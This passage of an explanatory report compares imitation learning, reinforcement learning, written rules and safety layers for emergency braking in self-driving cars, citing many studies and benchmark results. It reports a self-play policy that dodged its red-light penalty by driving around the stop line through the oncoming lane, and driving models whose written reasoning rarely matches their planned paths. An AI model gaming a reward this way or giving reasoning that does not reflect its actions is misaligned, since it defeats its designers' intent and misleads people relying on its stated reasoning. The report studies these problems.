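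If the driver braked at 3 m/s² and the policy outputs 2 m/s², that pair adds 1 to the loss. The computer adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over millions of pairs.

Choosing the loss function is itself a driving judgement, because it affects which path the model learns to take. Suppose half of the recorded drivers moved 2 m to the left around an obstacle and half moved 2 m to the right, and the loss is the squared distance from the recorded path. Always going left matches half the drivers and is 4 m off for the other half, so its average loss is 8. Going straight is always 2 m off, so its average loss is 4. Minimising this loss therefore favours driving straight into the obstacle.

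Developers can avoid this by having the policy give a probability to each possible action, and minimising

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This is the same surprisal measure, applied to the driver's action. A policy that assigns a 50% probability each to left and right scores well on it, and can then pick one side and commit to it.

### Small errors that compound

Either loss is an average over situations the human driver encountered. Once the policy is driving, its own actions affect which situations it encounters next. If it drifts 30 cm towards the kerb, it has a view of the road that is rare in data from good drivers, so it is more likely to err again and drift further.

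*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper limit on the total loss from a learned driving policy's mistakes. Let *ε* be the policy's chance of a mistake per step in the situations the human driver encountered, *T* the number of steps, and 1 the maximum loss per step.

1. At each step, the chance that the policy makes its first mistake is at most *ε*.
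2. After that mistake, it may be in a situation that the data don't cover. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs at most *T*.
3. The trouble can start at any of *T* steps, so the expected extra cost is at most *T* × *ε* × *T*.

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

*J* is the total cost of a drive and *π*\* is the expert. If a system makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong, the bound allows an average of one bad step over ten seconds and 36 over a minute. If mistakes never led to further mistakes, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.06.

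The bound describes the worst case. Lane keeping usually goes much better than that, because a car that has drifted a little can steer back. An emergency leaves less room for correction. If a policy starts braking half a second late at 50 km/h, the car travels 7 m further before it begins to slow, and no later decision can recover that distance.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

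1. Train a policy on the expert's driving.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything and repeat.

With DAgger, the extra error grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, *T*, provided the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes. The researchers tested it on a racing game whose track floats in space. Extra laps of demonstration didn't help ordinary imitation, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the car stopped falling off.

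A second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, offers a closer parallel to the problem with careful drivers. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. The program trained to copy it sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because no demonstration began from that position. Data from drivers who always slow early has the same gap, because it never shows what to do when a car hasn't slowed early enough.

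DAgger is awkward to use for real emergencies. Step 2 lets a half-trained policy drive into dangerous situations, so developers have to do it in a simulator or on a closed track. In step 3, people have to supply split-second actions for situations they didn't get into themselves.

Later theory made the problem look worse for steering and braking. Ross and colleagues counted mistakes, but a learned steering angle never matches the expert's exactly, so the theory has to measure how small differences grow. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert is smooth and predictable and the system settles down on its own after a disturbance. For example, at ten steps a second, an error that grows by 5% a step would be about 11 times its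 original size after five seconds and 130 times after ten.

Their result does not always hold for policies that commit to several actions at once or choose at random between distinct options. Both designs are now popular in robotics. If the system itself is unstable, as a car is once its rear tyres have lost grip, no choice of policy helps in the worst case. Sufficiently varied demonstrations do help, because they show the expert correcting many different errors.

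### Manufacturing the mistakes

Human drivers rarely supply that variety, so developers can create it. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a Waymo research policy on 26 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving. The policy took in a simplified overhead map, with other road users drawn as boxes, and predicted the car's path for the next two seconds. When trained only to copy human drivers, it would get stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street, or hit it.

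The researchers took recorded paths and, at the midpoint of each, moved the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. They also added penalties for overlapping another road user or leaving the road. The recordings contained no collisions, but some of the altered paths did, so the penalties could affect training. The researchers also tried weakening the training term that rewarded copying the driver, either by halving its weight or by switching it off at random for half the examples.

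They tested each version in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation.

| Training | Collisions when passing a parked car | Recovery from an off-centre start |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | about half | none |
| With displaced paths | about half | at least half |
| With displaced paths and penalties | about half | at least half |
| The same, copying at half weight | about half | all |
| The same, copying switched off at random | 10% | all |

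The last version was best overall, but it did worse than the half-weight version when coming up behind a slow car. It twice tried to squeeze past at high speed and grazed the edge of the road. Changing how the training treated copying had unintentionally altered the choice between braking and steering. Bansal and colleagues also had to judge how much weight to give displaced paths. They chose a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the policy wouldn't learn to swerve.

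The policy later drove a real car through turns and stop signs. The researchers said it wasn't yet fully competitive with conventional planning. It also took 160 ms to compute each path, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 m.

In their comparison on ordinary recordings, the copying-only version stayed closer to the human's path than the final version did, although it drove far worse. Closeness to human paths can therefore be a misleading measure of how well a policy drives. Engineers call this comparison an open-loop test, because the policy's output never moves the car. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives and its actions affect what happens next, so only this kind of test exposes compounding errors.

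### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also match the demonstrations for the wrong reason. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a policy trained on images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on. It scores well on recordings but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked.

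The car's own recent motion can mislead a policy in the same way. Bansal and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, because in the recordings the human driver has always begun to brake. When a policy that has learned this drives the car itself, no human has started braking, so the car doesn't stop.

Emergency braking is especially vulnerable to this fault. A two-second hard stop recorded at ten frames a second fills 20 frames. A policy that just repeats the car's previous action gets 19 of them right and misses only the frame where braking should start.

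Giving a driving policy more information can make it drive worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which policies that received the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than policies that didn't, yet drove much worse. A larger dataset doesn't fix this if past positions predict the human's driving equally well throughout it.

Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples, so the policy had to learn to base its actions on other information. To check what it relied on, they simulated 20 situations with and without the stop sign, and 20 with and without the other vehicles. The policy behaved correctly every time, which is much better evidence than a low loss that it was responding to the right things.

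The fault persisted after that fix. *Driving on Memory* (2026) recounts how planners given only the car's own motion and its route, with no view of the road, scored competitively on a popular open-loop benchmark. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) treats the problem as a continuing risk, since each known case has needed its own fix and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another.

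Performance drops when imitation-trained systems have to drive for themselves in closed-loop tests. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes much of this drop to reliance on the wrong cues, and proposes a training method that completed 48.6% of the tasks in a demanding simulated benchmark, a leading result at the time. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports that in preliminary runs for a 2026 driving challenge, most of the lost points came from collisions the policy had caused. Typically, the policy planned no braking for a slower or stationary vehicle ahead. The team added a separate emergency brake that acts when a detector finds an obstacle and the policy fails to slow down.

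### One frame in ten thousand

If one frame in 10,000 calls for hard braking, a policy that never brakes hard is 99.99% accurate. A policy can also have a low logarithmic loss without learning when to brake hard. If it gives hard braking a probability of one in 10,000 in every frame, regardless of what is on the road, its average loss is about 0.001 per frame. In a dataset as large as ChauffeurNet's, the frames that call for hard braking would add up to less than nine minutes.

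The usual answer is to make rare frames count for more. If each hard-braking frame counts *w* times, and the policy brakes when its output passes 50%, it will brake whenever

$$p > \frac{1}{1+w}$$

where *p* is the share of recorded drivers who braked hard in situations that look like this one. With *w* at 1,000 the threshold is 0.1%. That is the same threshold as for a hand-written rule that treats a collision as a thousand times worse than an unneeded stop. The weight on rare examples is therefore a statement about the relative harm of the two errors, even if the engineer chose it only because the test scores went up.

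Choosing which clips to include is another way of weighting them. Bansal and colleagues sampled their recordings at random, then removed long periods at a standstill. They also removed motorway driving, because their map reached only 64 m ahead. Both decisions were sensible, but they limited what the policy could learn. A developer who removed every clip with harsh braking, as a sign of poor driving, would also remove most of the emergencies.

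*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used a second model to pick out difficult clips. This model had learned from about 86,000 examples labelled by people to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove the clip again. Because the model predicted difficulty for that planner, it might miss situations that the planner handled well but a new policy would not.

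Waymo's researchers have published much more about their driving clips than about the drivers. Bansal and colleagues call their recordings "expert driving", and Lu and colleagues also use "expert" to describe more than 100,000 miles of driving from a fleet in San Francisco. Neither team describes a test that drivers had to pass to count as experts. Some later Waymo data mix manual and automated driving, so a policy trained on them partly copies earlier software. To capture the habits of competent, careful drivers, a developer would need to select for those habits, and hours behind the wheel are a weak proxy for them.

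### Adding a reward to the copying

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts in a simulator and receives a score called a reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase that reward. The policy can crash thousands of times in the simulator and learn from each crash, which it cannot do from demonstrations of safe driving.

Lu and colleagues combined the two methods by maximising the expected reward plus a weighted imitation term:

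$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

*R<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*, and *λ* sets the weight given to copying. The discount *γ*, here 0.92, makes later rewards count for less. The policy learns mostly from copying where demonstrations are plentiful and mostly from the reward where they are scarce. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. The table gives the failure rate on the hardest 1% of test clips.

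| Method | Trained on all clips | Trained on the hardest 10% | Trained on the hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 9.7% | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| Imitation while driving in simulation | 7.3% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Reward only | 5.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| Imitation plus reward | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

The combination had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method when both trained on the hardest 10%. Behaviour cloning got worse when it trained on only the hardest 1%, presumably because it also needs plenty of ordinary driving to copy.

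The combined policy's advantage disappeared on the full range of test clips. It failed in 2.8% of them and the better imitation method in 2.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It also covered only 88% of the distance that the human had driven, compared with 97% for the imitation method. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, so a car that slowed more than the human had might be hit from behind by a vehicle that would have braked in real traffic. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined policy, 15 were collisions of this general kind. The policy's true failure rate may be lower than the table shows, but tests in this simulator can't confirm that.

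The reward included a penalty at each step when the car was less than 1 m from another vehicle or the road edge. The penalty was the shortfall in metres, so it reached 1 point on contact with a vehicle and 2 points when the car was 1 m off the road. It didn't depend on speed, so a scrape at walking pace drew the same penalty per step as a crash at 70 km/h. Going a metre onto the verge drew twice the penalty of hitting a car, though in an emergency the verge may be the right place to go.

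The discount also reduces the weight the policy gives to future collisions. If the policy acts 15 times a second, the rate of the recordings, a collision two seconds away counts for about 8% as much as one happening now. Such a steep discount is poorly suited to teaching a car to slow down before a blind junction, though the car may learn some of this through imitation.

Developers could instead use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward from people's behaviour, but the result depends on how far ahead they assume people look. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note that several combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour. When they let the planning horizon vary with the situation, their model's accuracy in predicting what 47 people would do next in an overtaking game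 rose from 63% to 72%. Better predictions of people's behaviour don't settle which of the rewards that fit it a car should pursue.

Reinforcement learning is still used after imitation learning. The carmaker Xiaomi reports in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) that this further training, in a simulator that responds to the car's actions, led to fewer collisions and better time to collision. The tests that measured these improvements were also run in simulation.

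### Learning to drive without human drivers

Self-play uses no demonstrations. Many copies of one policy drive on the same simulated roads and learn by trial and error among each other. The best-known success is Gigaflow, which drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. Their main policy gained 57 years of simulated driving experience in 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor.

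The researchers rewarded the cars for reaching points along a route, keeping moving and staying near the centre of the lane. They penalised collisions, leaving the road, crossing a red light and accelerating or braking at more than 3 m/s². Each car had its own random weights for most of these rewards and penalties, so avoiding collisions outweighed everything else for some cars and counted for little for others. The researchers then staged situations to see which traffic rules the cars had learned to follow without a specific reward for doing so.

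| Situation | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| Starting in the wrong lane for a turn | Changed lane first in 127 of 128 cases, but only 1–3 s before left turns |
| Two cars meeting where one should give way | No collisions in 63 cases, but the car with priority gave way in 59% of them |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | Stopped in 39% of cases |
| Pedestrian already crossing | Stopped in 14%, passed behind the person in 71% and in front in 15% |

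The policies had learned to avoid each other, but not who should go first. Hiding the give-way lines changed the outcome in only one of the 63 cases. Avoiding collisions this way works among copies of the same policy, which all negotiate in the same way. But a human driver with priority expects the other car to wait and may not be ready to brake.

To stop the policy running red lights, the designers penalised it for crossing the stop line, but the training simulator drew that line only across the car's own lane. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed in a different simulator. Most of the others arose because the two simulators defined a violation differently.

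Two other settings affect how the policy handles emergencies. The strongest braking it could choose was 4 m/s², half of what a car can manage on a dry road, so a stop from 50 km/h took 24 m instead of 12 m. Training could not teach it to brake harder, because harder braking was not on its list of actions. The second setting is the size of the penalties. At the highest weights, which the researchers used for testing, the discomfort penalty for that stop would be about 0.35 points, and the penalty for a collision at 50 km/h would be about 2.4. On those two terms alone, full braking gives a better expected score only if the chance of a collision is above about 15%. The real threshold is lower, because a crash also ends the run and forfeits later rewards. The collision penalty only about doubles between 5 and 50 km/h, while the energy of the crash grows a hundredfold.

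In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested whether more realistic simulated people improve such training, both for motorway driving and for handing objects to a robot. The simulated people who most resembled real ones weren't consistently the best to train with. Even when the researchers knew exactly how people would behave in the test, training against different behaviour sometimes gave a better policy. Part of the reason may be that a realistic simulation contains as few emergencies as real traffic does.

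### Asking people to grade rare events

When there are few good demonstrations of an event, people can judge possible responses to it instead. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a public Waymo dataset built around this idea, with 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. In a trial of its search method on 6.4 million miles of driving, software picked out 0.1% as unusual, and people kept about 30% of that. The search covered cut-ins, debris, cyclists losing control and pedestrians behaving unexpectedly, as well as construction zones, which are rare but not always urgent.

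The grading went as follows.

1. A labeller watched the clip and marked the moment when the car had to make an important decision.
2. A model generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrowed them to about a dozen varied ones.
3. A trained rater chose three, at least one of which had to be a good response.
4. Each path started with 10 points. It lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or poor progress. Raters could deduct more if a path had several faults.

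Xu and colleagues call the raters experts and describe their instructions in detail, but not their driving experience. The point scale itself reflects a strong judgement. Taken literally, it deducts as many points for one safety fault as for needless braking and poor progress together. A path with one safety fault would still score 8, while the minimum for a safe and feasible path is 6. A rater would presumably give a much lower score to a path that hits a pedestrian, but the scale leaves that to the rater's discretion.

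The dataset's rater feedback score compares a policy's path with the three graded ones at 3 and 5 seconds. For each graded path the policy earns

$$s = s_{\text{rater}} \times 0.1^{\,\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right)}$$

The Δs are the distances between the two paths along and across the road, and the *τ*s are tolerances. The policy gets the rater's full score if it stays within the tolerances, and the score falls steeply beyond them. At 50 km/h, the tolerances are 4 m along the road and 1 m across it after 3 seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m after 5 seconds. The policy's final score is its best match of the three, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

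This is fairer than comparing the policy with a single human path, because two different responses can both be good. But 4 m is a large difference in hard braking. Suppose the top-rated path brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 2 m short of a pedestrian. A policy that brakes equally hard but 0.3 s later would need 4 m more to stop. It would hit the pedestrian at about 20 km/h and still score 10.

The choice of moment may also make the test easier. Xu and colleagues told labellers to find the earliest frame in which the event was visible, but also to choose one in which the car had already started to respond. The policies receive the car's recent motion, which may hint that it is time to brake. For those clips, the score would measure how well a policy continues a response more than whether it would have started one.

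The public leaderboard systems that Xu and colleagues describe scored between 7.54 and 7.99. Poutine, a language-based model, scored highest after reinforcement learning with the rater score itself as the reward. AutoVLA, another language-based model, used distance from the recorded path as its reward and scored 7.56. The models also differed in other ways, including their data, but the researchers think the reward was the main reason Poutine gained more. The result suggests that a policy can learn something from human grades that it doesn't learn from copying paths. A policy trained this way will also learn the score's tolerances and points scale, along with the raters' good sense.

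### Models that give reasons

Some recent driving models write out a reason before they act, for instance that the lane ahead is closed and the car should slow down and move left. In Nvidia's Alpamayo models, one part produces this reasoning and another generates the car's path. If the reasoning determined the path, people could read the judgement in ordinary language and correct it.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested whether models' planned paths match their reasoning. They used recordings from a set of a thousand unusual scenarios, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. Software extracted the steering and speed changes from each model's reasoning and compared them with those in its planned path. Across ten models, the two matched completely in 3% to 50% of scenarios. Alpamayo 2 planned the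 best paths, but they matched its reasoning completely in only 14% of scenarios.

Complete agreement is a strict standard because it requires four separate actions to match. On average, 56% of Alpamayo 2's stated actions agreed with its path, which is still far too low for anyone to rely on the text to know what the car is about to do.

When the researchers then hid the reasoning from the part of the model that generates the path, Alpamayo 2's score on their ten-point scale rose from 5.06 to 5.10, and Alpamayo 1.5's from 4.69 to 4.81. When they made the text nonsensical, both models still planned largely sensible paths. The written reasoning evidently had little influence on the path. The reasoning models as a group had done better than the older designs in the comparison, but these results suggest that the written reasoning wasn't the cause, at least for Alpamayo.

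All of this was open-loop, so it doesn't show how the models would cope with the results of their own actions. It also doesn't show why a model fails to brake. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes two possible causes. The hazard may be missing from the model's internal picture of the scene, or it may be there without affecting the path. Better perception would fix only the first. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) adds that standard driving scores can't show whether a language-based model has understood causes or found new shortcuts in the wording.

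Wagner and colleagues also turned the models' stated actions directly into a path, so that the path had to match them. Eight of the ten models then planned better, by up to 1.3 points. The two Alpamayo models, which were the best planners, got worse by about 0.4 points each, so a developer would have had to give up some performance to get a readable judgement from them.

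## Choosing between written rules and learned policies, and combining them

Developers can write rules for emergencies by hand, train a policy from data, or combine the two. Their choice affects how the car responds and how easily other people can find errors in its judgement.

### What each method offers in an emergency

People can inspect a written rule. Anyone who read Uber's emergency rule before the Tempe crash could have found the one-second pause and the jerk limit. A neural network has no line of code that states such a rule. Utesch, Brandies and colleagues (2020), in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars*, point out that its source code describes how the network learns, so reviewing the code doesn't show how the car will react. But reading a rule doesn't reveal all its effects either. It took a calculation to show how much Uber's jerk limit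 mattered.

Rules are also easier to change than learned policies, but changing them is not always safe. Uber used the same jerk limit to define an emergency and to cap braking, so changing it for one purpose would have changed it for the other. An engineer can at least search the code for every use of a number, whereas retraining a network can alter any of its behaviour. When Waymo's researchers weakened the copying term, they unintentionally changed how their policy chose between braking and steering.

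Learned policies have an advantage in situations that nobody wrote a rule for. Uber's software had no rule for people crossing away from a crosswalk, but the training data for a policy learned from city traffic would have included many of them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for using data, rather than "brittle human priors", to determine what is relevant. Learning helps less in emergencies, because the data contain few of them.

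Written rules and learned policies also fail differently. A faulty rule fails whenever its conditions arise, so the fault is easier to reproduce and fix. A network gives the same output for identical input, but Utesch and colleagues note that two scenes that look alike to a person can be very different to the network. It may therefore brake for one pedestrian and not for another in almost the same place.

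Engineers can refute some written rules with arithmetic alone. For example, they can calculate that a fixed time-to-collision threshold would trigger braking too late at high speed. To refute a learned policy, they have to find a failure by testing. If the policy passes 300 tests drawn at random from a set of situations, its failure rate in that set is probably below 1%, but the result doesn't carry over to other situations.

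Written rules suit hard braking better than they suit most other driving tasks, because it involves simple physics and a brief judgement. Learned policies are more useful a few seconds earlier, when the car has to recognise from many small cues that a cyclist is about to swerve.

### Head-to-head results

Many researchers compare planners on nuPlan, a benchmark made from recorded city driving. Each planner drives in simulation and earns up to 100 points for safety, progress and comfort. In 2023 rule-based planners were well ahead of learned ones. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule more than twenty years old, drove better than all the leading learned planners.

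Learned planners were better than rule-based ones at predicting what the human driver had done, but worse at driving among traffic that reacted to them. In *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving* (2024), the learned planner Urban Driver scores 82 for matching the human's route and 50 for driving in reacting traffic, while the rule-based PDM-Closed scores 42 for matching the route and 92 for driving in reacting traffic. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the planner that won the nuPlan competition was mostly rule-based, with some learned refinement.

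Learned planners have since overtaken the old rule, which scores 77, according to *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026). The second test, interPlan, contains unfamiliar situations such as crashed cars and jaywalkers.

| Planner | How it decides | nuPlan, 1,118 scenarios | interPlan, 80 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Written rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive | Learned from recordings | 85.4 | 37.0 |
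| Gigaflow | Learned by self-play | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive* | Learned, with further processing of its paths | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Chooses between PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* | 94.2 | 54.1 |

The combined planner scores highest on both tests, and its lead is larger in unfamiliar situations. Part of that lead may come from its scoring formula, which its designers modelled on nuPlan's own. InterPlan also has only ten scenarios of each type, so a few lucky choices could affect the scores.

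The ranking also depends on the simulated traffic. In the usual version of nuPlan, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which is also the basis of PDM-Closed. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced those cars with ones that had learned from real traffic. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while a learned planner, Diffusion-Planner, rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed still led, 90.6 to 88.5.

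The new traffic may favour learned planners, since the traffic and the planners come from similar methods and data. But on the hard set, the human drivers' recorded paths scored 85.9 in the new traffic and 68.8 in the old. Good human driving should score well, so the new traffic seems to be the fairer test.

### Filtering the planned paths

Mosaic combines its two planners by checking their paths before the car follows either one:

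1. Each planner proposes a path.
2. A shared check forecasts where other road users will be, assuming that they hold their speed and direction. It discards any path that would cause an at-fault collision within 2 s.
3. A formula scores the remaining paths, with more weight on time to collision than on progress or comfort, and the car takes the best one.
4. If no path remains, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

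Le Large and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones prevented collisions.

| Set-up | At-fault collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 | 92.2 |
| FlowDrive* with its original check | 25 | 93.0 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive* with the shared check | 15 | 93.4 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 16 | 94.2 |

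The check prevented the collisions, and the second planner improved the rest of the driving. The planners' original checks were weak because they acted only below 5 m/s (18 km/h) and braked at only 4.05 m/s², the benchmark's limit for comfortable braking. Suppose a car would reach a stationary obstacle in 2 s at its current speed, and takes 0.2 s to respond. It can stop in time from about 52 km/h if it brakes at 4.05 m/s², and from about 104 km/h at 8 m/s².

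Of the 16 remaining collisions, Le Large and colleagues attribute twelve to faults in the benchmark, such as a scenario that begins with an unavoidable crash. The other four came from noisy perception and the simple forecast, which can't anticipate that a car is about to turn. The emergency stop was used in only 0.12% of time steps, because when one planner's path failed the check, the other planner's path usually passed.

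### A safety layer over the learned plan

A safety layer can also correct a single learned policy. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes three usual parts: a monitor that detects danger, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a mechanism that controls when the fallback takes over. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of SafetyNet, whose simple rules can modify a learned path that breaks traffic law, is physically impossible or will probably end in a collision.

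Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added such a layer to a learned driver without retraining it. Many times a second, the layer works as follows:

1. It takes the driver's steering and speed command, along with the objects the driver has detected, the radar readings and the planned path.
2. Five rules turn these into limits on the command. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply for the speed. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).
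3. If the command breaks a limit, the layer substitutes the nearest command that satisfies all of them.

The researchers tested the layer in simulation on 100 pairs of short routes. Each pair posed the same hazard, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. The layer raised the share of routes completed cleanly from 70.7% to 81.3% when the objects were unfamiliar, but lowered it slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%, when they were familiar. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%.

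The trade-off was that the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%, and ran out of time more often. Because the layer can block a bad plan but can't produce a better one, it could only stop the car and leave it there when the learned driver planned a path into oncoming traffic.

Two other planners on the same benchmark received the simulator's exact information about the scene. PDM-Lite-F2D, which uses written rules, completed 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes cleanly, while PlanT 2.0, a learned planner, completed 58.0%. However, the benchmark's creators had adapted the rules and knew which hazards to expect. The result shows how well rules work when someone has foreseen the danger and perception is perfect, but neither condition can be assumed in real driving.

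Waymo calls its independent checking layer non-negotiable. A Waymo vice president told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing end-to-end designs. Waymo's experience gives its view weight, but the company published no figures comparing the two designs, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour it because of its head start. The checking layer enforces physical limits and traffic law, but it also uses AI, so people can't necessarily read everything behind its decisions as they could read a short list of rules.

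### When to override, and when the override is wrong

A safety layer needs its own threshold. Guan and colleagues warn that a layer that is too strict can freeze the car, while one that is too loose adds little protection. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested this trade-off with a learned driver in a racing simulator. Their filter limits how quickly the car may use up its safety margin:

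$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

Here *h* is the clearance the car would keep if it made the best available emergency stop, and *γ* is the share of that clearance it may lose in one step. With 2 m of clearance, the car must keep at least 1.84 m at the next step under a cautious *γ* of 0.08, but only 0.9 m under a permissive *γ* of 0.55. A third version varied *γ* with a measure of how familiar the scene was to the learned driver. Each version drove 60 laps with the grip the filter assumed and 60 with much less grip.

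| Filter | Crashes, expected grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Cautious | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Varies with familiarity | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

Both fixed settings were safe as long as the filter's assumption about grip held. When it failed, only the spare margin prevented crashes. That margin added about a second to each lap, which would be well worth it on a public road.

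The varying filter did best, but partly by luck. Its familiarity measure can't detect grip. The filter became stricter at sharp corners because the driver hadn't trained on them, and low grip also happened to matter most there. On a familiar bend with unexpected ice, the filter might stay permissive.

An override can also cause a crash. Needless hard braking can get the car hit from behind, and full braking halfway through a swerve uses up the grip the tyres need for steering. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reduce this risk by narrowing the zone their obstacle rule covers when the planned path bends around an obstacle. The layer then relies on the learned driver's swerve, so the designer has to decide when that is justified.

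A safety layer can avoid some false alarms by using information from the learned system. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safety layer uses the learned system's estimate of the lane to detect when a falsely reported obstacle is outside the car's path. It then often releases the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. But this makes the layer partly dependent on the system it is supposed to check, so a wrong lane estimate could prevent necessary braking.

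Frequent overrides by the safety filter are themselves a warning sign. Guan and colleagues note that a filter can mask weaknesses in the planner, so developers should test the planner both with and without it.

### Turning rules into rewards

A safety layer applies its rules while the car is driving. Developers can instead use rules only during training, as rewards, but then nothing enforces them on the road. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) tries this training-only approach with three parts of the UK Highway Code: suitable speed, safe following distance and priority for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

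1. They trained a model that takes in images and text to copy an "expert", using about 20,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA. The expert was itself a rule-based program.
2. For each image, the model then proposed four actions, and a simple calculation projected where each would take the car.
3. A separate vision-language model identified features of the scene, such as a wet road or a waiting pedestrian. Logical rules used these to decide which parts of the Code applied.
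4. Each applicable rule gave an action +1 if the action satisfied it and −1 if not. The reward was the average of these scores plus a small bonus for compliance, minus a penalty for departing from the expert's action.

On about 3,600 held-out samples, the model passed 92.9% of rule checks after copying alone and 97.6% after the best of three reward-training methods. The final model always slowed when it should have given way to a pedestrian, which the model trained only to copy had never done. On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%.

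The researchers then retrained the model with one rule missing from the reward each time.

| Rules in the reward | Priority violations | Speed violations | Distance violations | Throttle error | Steering error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% | 19.3% | 6.5% |
| No priority rule | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 21.0% | 5.7% |
| No speed rule | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% | 21.5% | 6.8% |
| No distance rule | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% | 20.6% | 7.0% |

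The last two columns show how far the model's controls were from the expert's. Reward training brought them much closer, cutting the throttle error from 47.4% to about 19%. The second row is evidence that this closer copying doesn't explain the better compliance. Without the priority rule, the model copied the expert about as well, and steered slightly more like it, but priority violations returned. The expert also broke some of the rules, so copying it perfectly would have reproduced those faults.

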